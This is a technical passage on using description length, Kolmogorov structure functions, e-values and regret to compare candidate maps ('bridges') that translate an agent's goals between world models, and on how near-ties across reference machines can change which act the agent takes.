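Normalised maximum likelihood also cannot rank bridges that give the data the same probability. This avoids an arbitrary preference, but it is a difficulty when the choice of bridge matters. Consider the class containing the two bridges for the lamp in the sealed box. Both give every record the same probability, so the maximum over the class is that probability, the sum of these maxima over all records is 1, and the complexity is 0 bits. A two-part code would use one bit to specify the bridge. Normalised maximum likelihood uses none, because the choice does not affect the data, even though it matters greatly to an agent that wants the lamp on.

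### Choosing the classes and sharing out the bits

Every bridge belongs to many classes. The corridor bridge g is one of four maps that merge two neighbouring locations, so specifying it takes 2 bits once we have named that class. It is also one of the 1,024 definite maps, so it takes 10 bits within that class. In a third class, maps that shrink the new corridor onto the old by a linear formula and round halves up, g is the only member, so it takes no bits.

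The code must also name the class. If a class has weight q, its name takes −log q bits, and by Kraft's inequality the weights can't add up to more than 1. Giving one class a shorter name therefore means giving others longer names. Suppose there are only two classes, the four merging maps with weight q and the rounding formula with weight 1 − q. The bridge f belongs only to the first class, while g belongs to both and can be coded through whichever gives the shorter code.

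| Weight of the merging maps | f | g | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255/256 | 2 bits | 2 bits | none |
| 1/2 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 1/256 | 10 bits | almost 0 | 10 bits |

The coordinates are the same in every row. If the second class rounded halves down instead, it would contain f and not g, and the last column would favour f.

Grünwald and Roos recommend equal weights when there are few classes. For a large or infinite collection, they suggest thinking directly about code lengths, as in the code for choosing variables. Equal weights make the result depend on how we count classes. If we list the rounding formula twice, once as a multiplication and once as a division, its share of the weight rises from a half to two thirds. A user can also change the weight of a whole class without noticing. For example, widening the log-odds grid from ±10 to ±20 adds one bit to the code length of every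 bridge in the class. This doesn't change the order within the class, but it puts every member at a one-bit disadvantage relative to bridges in other classes.

In principle, agreeing on a reference machine settles the choice of class and weights, because the shortest program uses whichever are best on that machine. But the programs that name these classes are a few dozen bits long, and which of them is shorter depends on small details of the machine. In practice, whoever writes the codes down chooses the classes.

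### Several descriptions with the same total length

Even with one machine and one class, the shortest total may not identify a single map. Kolmogorov proposed a way of studying this in 1974. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, worked it out in detail. The data are a string x, and a model is any finite set S of strings that contains x. A two-part description first gives the set, in K(S) bits, and then the position of x in a list of its members, in log |S| bits. The structure function gives the best second part for each limit α on the first:

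h_x(α) = min { log |S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ α }.

The total, K(S) + log |S|, can't be smaller than K(x) by more than a constant, since any two-part description is also a description of x. Once α is large enough, the total stays at this minimum. Suppose x is a string of 500 zeros followed by 500 coin flips, and the simplest sets take 20 or 30 bits to describe.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the string | Total |
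|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 bits | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Those that start with 500 zeros | 30 | 500 | 530 |
| Those that also share the next 200 bits | 230 | 300 | 530 |
| This string alone | 530 | 0 | 530 |

The last three totals are equal, because each coin flip takes one bit whether it is in the model or in the data. Most people would choose the second row, since it contains all the regularity and none of the noise. Vereshchagin and Vitányi use the term "minimal sufficient statistic" for the simplest model that reaches the minimum. Its complexity is known as the sophistication of the string.

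Bridges have the same freedom, and for them it affects goals. Suppose the old model divides temperatures into hot and cold, and an old thermostat has a light that shows which. The agent visits 1,000 states of its new model once each, and a simple threshold agrees with the light in all but ten. One bridge is the threshold alone, and the code for the data lists the ten disagreements as errors of the light. A second bridge includes the ten states as exceptions to the threshold. Either way, it takes about 88 bits to state how many such states there are and which ones they are, so the total description lengths are equal. But if the agent wants to be somewhere hot, the two bridges give opposite values to those ten states.

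More data could break the tie. If the agent goes back and finds mismatches with the light at the same ten states, the second bridge already encodes them, while the first needs another 88 bits. If the mismatches occur at different states, the second bridge does worse. Until then, the usual rule for equal totals is to choose the simpler map, which means treating every unrepeated exception as noise.

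That rule requires knowing when two totals are equal, but totals are only meaningful up to a constant. Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, therefore defines sophistication with a tolerance c, as the complexity of the simplest model whose total is at most K(x) + c. Suppose one map takes 50 bits and gives a total of 1,005, and another takes 600 bits and gives the minimum total of 1,000. A tolerance of 4 selects the second map and a tolerance of 5 selects the first. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) shows that, for some strings, changing the tolerance by a constant can greatly change the sophistication. Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015), in *Two Problems for Sophistication*, conclude that it may be impossible to measure objectively how much of a string is structure.

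Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove a result more favourable to the method as a whole. They call x typical of a set S if no description of x given S is much shorter than its position in a list of S's members, which means that nothing simple distinguishes x from the other members. They prove that, at each level of complexity, the data are about as typical as possible of a model with the shortest total description. A short total is therefore good evidence that a model has captured the regularities in the data. They also show that renaming all the strings with a short program hardly changes the structure function, and that the theory is the same when the models are probability distributions or computable functions instead of sets.

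These results suggest that the choice of class matters less than the corridor example implies, but they are about very broad classes. Vereshchagin and Vitányi warn that the results don't carry over directly to the narrower families that statisticians use, and the practical codes for bridges are also narrow. Most of the results also hold only up to terms of order log n for a string of n bits. For a record of a million bits, that is 20 bits times an unstated constant, which could exceed the gaps between f and g in this section, since none was larger than 10 bits.

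## When a difference in bits is decisive

A change of code can reverse a gap of a few bits, like those in the corridor, while a gap of several million bits keeps its sign on any serious reference machine. Between these extremes, how large the gap must be depends on why the agent trusts it. The agent may trust it because it keeps its sign on every machine that people would accept, because it grows as observations come in, or because it represents strong odds on one trusted machine. The agent doesn't need a gap if all the remaining bridges lead to the same act.

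### The same order on every admissible machine

Suppose people agree on a set of admissible machines, any two of which can emulate each other with at most c extra bits. By the round-trip argument, if one bridge is more than 2c bits shorter than another on one of these machines, it is shorter on all of them. For example, if c = 1,000 and one machine needs 500 bits for bridge f and 2,600 for bridge g, then f is shorter than g on every machine in the set.

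A smaller gap may also keep its sign, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it. If the admissible machines are a few real languages, people can write both bridges in each language and compare the lengths. A gap of 100 bits might favour f in all of them.

Such a comparison covers only the programs that people have found. A short program for f shows that f is short, but showing that g is long requires a proof that no short program for g exists. By Chaitin's theorem, no one can prove from 500 bits of axioms that a specific object takes more than 1,627 bits on his LISP machine, even if it takes 2,600. A gap between known programs is therefore provisional, since someone may find a shorter program for g.

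### Near-ties are not transitive

If f ties with g and g ties with h, it doesn't follow that f ties with h. Suppose there are three admissible machines, with c = 50, so that a gap is decisive if it exceeds 100 bits. Three bridges have these lengths:

| Machine | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 260 | 325 |
| Second | 245 | 240 | 310 |
| Third | 220 | 285 | 280 |

No bridge's length changes by more than 50 bits from one machine to another, so the gap between two bridges changes by at most 100 bits. On the first machine, f is 60 bits shorter than g, and g is 65 bits shorter than h, so both pairs are near-ties. The second machine reverses f and g, and the third reverses g and h. But f is 125 bits shorter than h on the first machine, so it is also shorter than h on the other two.

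The test therefore yields only a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of bridges unranked. The ranking has no cycles, because "shorter on every admissible machine" is transitive. But we can't group unranked bridges together as equals, because g would have to share a group with both f and h, which are ranked against each other.

An agent that treats tied bridges as interchangeable could move from f to g and then from g to h, and end up with a bridge that f beats on every machine. In a chain of 50 bridges, each 60 bits longer than the one before, the last is 2,940 bits longer than the first. The agent can avoid this drift by comparing each candidate with the shortest bridge available instead of the one it currently uses.

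Mindermann and Armstrong need to compare planner-reward pairs both with each other and with the shortest pair. They call two pairs "of comparable complexity" if their lengths differ by at most c bits. This relation is not transitive, so a chain of small steps can connect a short pair to a much longer one. But they call a pair "amongst the lowest complexity" only if it is within c bits of the minimum, so such a chain can't bring in a much longer pair.

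### Growth with evidence

More observations can make a gap decisive if the bridges predict differently. In an example from *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, two people encode the same long record of independent observations, using codes based on different probabilities. By the law of large numbers, the person whose code is shorter on average almost certainly gets the shorter encoding, by an amount proportional to the length of the record. So if two bridges differ by an average of d bits per observation, the gap after n observations is about n · d, while the constant for changing reference machines does not grow with n.

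If d is 0.01 bits per observation and the round-trip constant is 2,000 bits, the gap between two bridges of equal length reaches the constant after 200,000 observations. If the worse predictor is 500 bits shorter, this takes 250,000 observations.

A difference as small as 0.01 bits per observation can be decisive with enough observations. Suppose an event happens half the time, and one bridge gives it a probability of 50% while the other gives it 56%. The second bridge loses about 0.01 bits per observation. After 100 observations, the expected gap is only 1 bit, with a standard deviation of 1.7 bits, so the worse bridge is still ahead about a quarter of the time. After 200,000 observations, the expected gap is about 2,000 bits, with a standard deviation of about 80 bits, so the worse bridge has almost no chance of being ahead.

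An agent that ignores small gaps can still learn to predict well. In *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) study a predictor that at each step may use any hypothesis whose total description length is within C bits of the minimum. They measure its error at each step by the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities. If the true hypothesis is in the class and has prior weight w, the expected total error over all time is at most 336 · 2^C / w. Raising C by one bit doubles this bound, and they construct cases in which the error grows at that rate.

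The slack has to stay fixed as the record grows. Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent accepts any hypothesis whose total is within 1% of the best. After n tosses the best total is about n bits, so the slack is about 0.01 · n bits. A hypothesis that gives heads a probability of 55% needs only about 0.007 extra bits per toss, so the agent could keep using it forever. Li and colleagues prove that proportional slack can lead to infinite total error, however small the percentage. Even a fixed slack can fail if the score counts each bit of the hypothesis as less than one bit, because copying the record into the hypothesis may then lower the total.

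Treating all bridges within 2c bits of the shortest as equal allows a fixed slack, so in principle it does no lasting harm to the agent's forecasts. But with 2,000 bits of slack, the bound exceeds 2^2000, too large to be useful in practice. The theorem also covers only predictions, not values. The two bridges for the lamp in the sealed box make the same predictions, so choosing between them can't cause prediction error, yet they lead to opposite acts. In every predictive tie, d is 0 and the gap never grows.

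### Bits as odds on one machine

An agent that trusts a single machine can interpret a gap of k bits as prior odds of 2^k to 1, as in the derivation by Vitányi and Li. A gap of 20 bits then means odds of about a million to one.

Other machines may give very different odds. If c = 50, a gap of 20 bits on the trusted machine could be 120 bits on another admissible machine, or 80 bits in the opposite direction, so the odds could range from 2^120 to 1 in favour of the first bridge to 2^80 to 1 against it.

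The odds also need not express anyone's beliefs. Grünwald and Roos point out that a statistician may give a simple model a large weight because it is likely to be useful when data are scarce, while expecting a more complicated model to do better later. A Bayesian who gives it the same weight thinks the simple model is likely to be true. Betting on the shorter of two tied bridges makes sense only if the odds express a belief of this kind, namely that people's goals tend to translate by short bridges, and nobody has shown that they do.

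The gap between tied bridges is also not evidence in the usual sense. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) collects 21 requirements that various schools of statistics have placed on a measure of evidence. One is that evidence should depend only on the data and not on the analyst, which Bayesians reject but two other schools accept. The gap fails this requirement because it comes entirely from the analyst's choice of machine.

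### The no-hypercompression inequality

Bits have a firmer meaning when they measure how much a code compresses data. Let P be a hypothesis that gives every possible record x a probability. The ideal code for P describes x in −log P(x) bits. The no-hypercompression inequality, named after the statistician Andrew Barron's work, limits how often another code can do better if P is true. Dębowski (2009), in *The Redundancy of a Computable Code on a Noncomputable Distribution*, gives a short proof of one version. The basic argument runs as follows:

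1. Choose any prefix-free code before seeing the data, and let L(x) be the length of its code word for x. Define Q(x) = 2^(−L(x)). By Kraft's inequality, these weights add up to at most 1.
2. If P is true, the expected value of Q(x)/P(x) is Σ P(x) · Q(x)/P(x). This equals Σ Q(x), so it is at most 1.
3. A quantity that is never negative and has a mean of at most 1 reaches 2^k with probability at most 2^(−k). This is Markov's inequality.
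4. The ratio reaches 2^k exactly when the chosen code is at least k bits shorter than the ideal code for P.

If P is true, the probability that another code saves 20 bits or more over the ideal code for P is less than one in a million. Dębowski also considers a record that keeps growing. With probability 1, a prefix-free code for strings of any length matches or beats the ideal code for P at only finitely many lengths.

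The code must be chosen before the data are seen. As *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* notes, anyone who has already seen the data can design a code that describes them with the single digit 1. The same trick produced the machine with a one-bit program for g.

Chugg and colleagues call a ratio such as Q/P an e-value, a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. They compare it to the winnings in a game whose odds are fair if P is true. A gambler who stakes one dollar against P ends up with about a million dollars when the rival code saves 20 bits. Even if the gambler checks the total after every observation and stops at the best moment, the chance of ever reaching a million dollars is at most one in a million if P is true.

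*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) shows that this freedom holds for code lengths that come from a single probability distribution over sequences, but not in general for normalised maximum likelihood. With a coin of unknown bias, normalised maximum likelihood for two tosses gives heads followed by tails a probability of 0.1. For three tosses, the two sequences that begin this way get 0.103 in total. The gambler's expected winnings would therefore rise slightly between the second and third tosses even if the coin were fair. Code lengths from a universal prior don't have this defect, but they can't be computed.

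When bridges predict differently, this can provide evidence much sooner than the test across machines. Suppose the agent names the 50% bridge in advance as the rival to the 56% bridge. On average, the rival leads by 20 bits after about 2,000 observations, which is strong evidence against the 56% bridge. A lead of 2,000 bits takes about 200,000 observations. If the agent instead picks the rival afterwards from a long list, it must subtract the number of bits needed to specify the rival, which depends on the machine.

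### The effective p-value

A thousand tails in a row would convince anyone that a coin is not fair. But every sequence of 1,000 tosses has the same probability, 2^(−1000), so a low probability alone can't be the reason. The event is also simple, which is why Bauwens and colleagues combine an event's complexity C(A) with its probability Pr[A] in what they call an effective p-value:

2^C(A) · Pr[A].

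The first factor works like the Bonferroni correction in statistics. If any of k equally improbable events would have caught our attention, seeing one of them is k times weaker evidence than seeing an event we had named in advance. About 2^C events have complexity C or less, so we multiply the probability by 2^C.

A complicated event can still be stronger evidence than a simple one. An event with complexity 1,000 and probability 2^(−2000) has an effective p-value of 2^(−1000), which is smaller than the 2^(−900) of the earlier example with complexity 100.

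If a sequence of n coin tosses has complexity n − d, its effective p-value is 2^(−d). The shortfall of d bits is the sequence's randomness deficiency, a concept Levin introduced. *E-variables and tests of randomness for distribution classes* (2026) describes the deficiency as an optimal test of randomness whose exponential is an e-value.

Bauwens and colleagues warn against using these numbers as a formal standard of proof, for instance in court. They call the necessary precision completely unrealistic, because the complexity is in the exponent and depends on the machine. They also mention Gurevich and Passmore's proposal to consider only events that people can specify in a restricted language. This would make the count of simple events more definite, but somebody would have to choose the language.

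### Why a short bridge is not evidence of what people meant

These measures can give strong evidence that a known choice of bridge wasn't random, but they don't necessarily support choosing the shortest bridge. Suppose a new model has 64 states and an old one has 8, so there are 2^192 definite maps between them, and one of these maps has a 26-bit description. If we somehow learned that the programmers intended this map, we could confidently reject the hypothesis that they picked a map at random. The event has complexity 26 and would have probability 2^(−192) under random choice, so the effective p-value would be 2^(−166).

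But the agent has only found that one of the 2^192 maps has a short description. This finding has probability 1 whichever map the programmers intended, so it isn't evidence for any particular map.

Even strong evidence that the choice was not random would not identify the intended bridge. Chugg and colleagues make a similar point about files of supposedly random bits. If the compression program zip shortens such a file considerably, that is strong evidence that the bits aren't random, but it isn't evidence that they came from the complicated distribution that corresponds to zip's code lengths.

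A gambler can't learn anything by betting on one tied bridge against the other, either, because each bet returns exactly the stake.

### Whether the choice changes the act

A tie is harmless if all the tied bridges lead to the same act. For de Blanc's goal of standing at the right end, f and g agree. If a model has ten interchangeable particles and the goal is to have at least five of them in a box, all 3,628,800 ways of matching particles to names give the same utility.

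We can use regret to tell when a tie does matter. An act's regret under a bridge is the utility of the best available act under that bridge minus the utility of the act itself. Suppose the agent starts at the left end of the corridor, being in the right half has a utility of 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. The bridge g counts the middle location as part of the right half, but f doesn't. For the lamp, suppose "on" has a utility of 1, "off" has a utility of 0, and pressing the button carries no penalty.

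| Act | Regret under one bridge | Regret under the other |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the middle location | 0.9 (f) | 0 (g) |
| Walk one step further | 0 (f) | 0.1 (g) |
| Leave the lamp alone | 0 (first state is "on") | 1 (second state is "on") |
| Press the button when the box is in the first state | 1 (first state is "on") | 0 (second state is "on") |

In the corridor, the agent can walk one step further and lose at most 0.1, but with the lamp, either act risks the whole value of the goal.

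If the agent treats the gap as odds, it can use the table to work out how large a gap it needs. Stopping at the middle location has the lower expected regret only if the odds for g are better than 9 to 1, which takes a gap of about 3.2 bits. In general, the threshold is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two possible regrets. If one mistake is a million times worse than the other, the agent needs a gap of about 20 bits before it risks the worse one. To be sure of passing the threshold on every admissible machine, it needs 2c more bits. For the lamp, the two regrets are equal, so the threshold is 0 and even a tiny gap decides the act. The choice of machine therefore has its greatest effect when a mistake means losing the whole goal.

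An agent that knows nothing about the goal can't avoid the risk by choosing its policy cleverly. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that for every policy there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. To prove this, let M be the largest possible regret, and let R be a reward under which some policy, the worst policy, has regret M. If another policy earns v under R, its regret there is the best possible value minus v. Under the opposite reward, −R, its regret is at least v minus the worst policy's value under R. These two amounts add up to M, so one of them must be at least M/2. An agent that tosses a coin to decide about the lamp has an expected regret of one half under each bridge.

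### What an agent can do about an unresolved tie

If the bridges might predict differently, the agent can look for evidence that distinguishes them. That evidence is worth at most the expected regret of acting without it. With odds of 4 to 1 for f, an agent that walks past the middle location has an expected regret of 0.02, so even a perfectly reliable answer is worth no more than a fifth of a step. With even odds about the lamp, an answer is worth up to 0.5, and the agent might reasonably spend a lot on an instrument that could see into the box, though no instrument would help with the corridor's middle location.

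The agent's designers can also add an explicit normative assumption, for example that a location counts as part of the right half only if it is closer to the right end than to the left. This selects f whichever programming language the agent uses. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would make it possible to infer the rest. They also cite work showing that a wrong model of someone's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence, so an assumption that covers many cases needs more scrutiny than one about a single location.

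Another option is for the agent to ask the people whose values are at stake a few questions about the states on which the tied bridges disagree. If the threshold between cold and hot could be at any of 1,000 temperatures, ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, because each answer can rule out half of the remaining temperatures. People probably don't have such an exact threshold, and their answers will become unreliable as the questions get close to it. The agent would still have narrowed the uncertainty to a small band of temperatures that people themselves can't classify.

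Finally, the agent can avoid acts that are bad under one of the tied bridges but not under another. In the corridor this takes one extra step. With the lamp it can't, since leaving the lamp alone is also bad under one of the bridges. But it can at least avoid breaking the button, so that people can still correct a mistake later.

This caution becomes useless if too many bridges are tied. By length alone, probably all 1,024 definite maps for the corridor are near-ties at a threshold of 747 bits, and any act would be bad under some of them. The agent must first use its observations to remove the maps that predict badly. Of the maps that keep the locations in order, only f and g then remain, and the agent can find an act that is nearly as good as possible under both.

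### Who chooses the admissible machines

Everything that relies on a set of admissible machines faces the objection that someone has to choose the set, when its purpose was to avoid an arbitrary choice of a single machine. If the set includes a machine with a one-bit program for g, no rival bridge can be shorter than g on every machine in the set. With only one machine in the set, every gap is decisive again.

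Defenders can reply that a stated set is easier to examine than a hidden constant. Anyone can add a machine to the list, repeat the comparison and see which conclusions change. People don't have to agree on c either. The theorem guarantees the order if c is less than half the gap, so if f is 300 bits shorter than g, the order holds for any c below 150. Readers can accept the ranking if they think reasonable machines differ by 50 bits, but not if they think the difference is 500. The list should also include the practical codes, since a change of coordinates can reorder bridges even when the machine stays the same.

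This reply doesn't justify any particular set of machines, and the objection is right that the theory doesn't supply one. But the reply makes some arbitrary choices easy to spot. A set that ranks f and g in the corridor must leave out the mirror image of each of its machines, and whoever chose the set would have to explain why.
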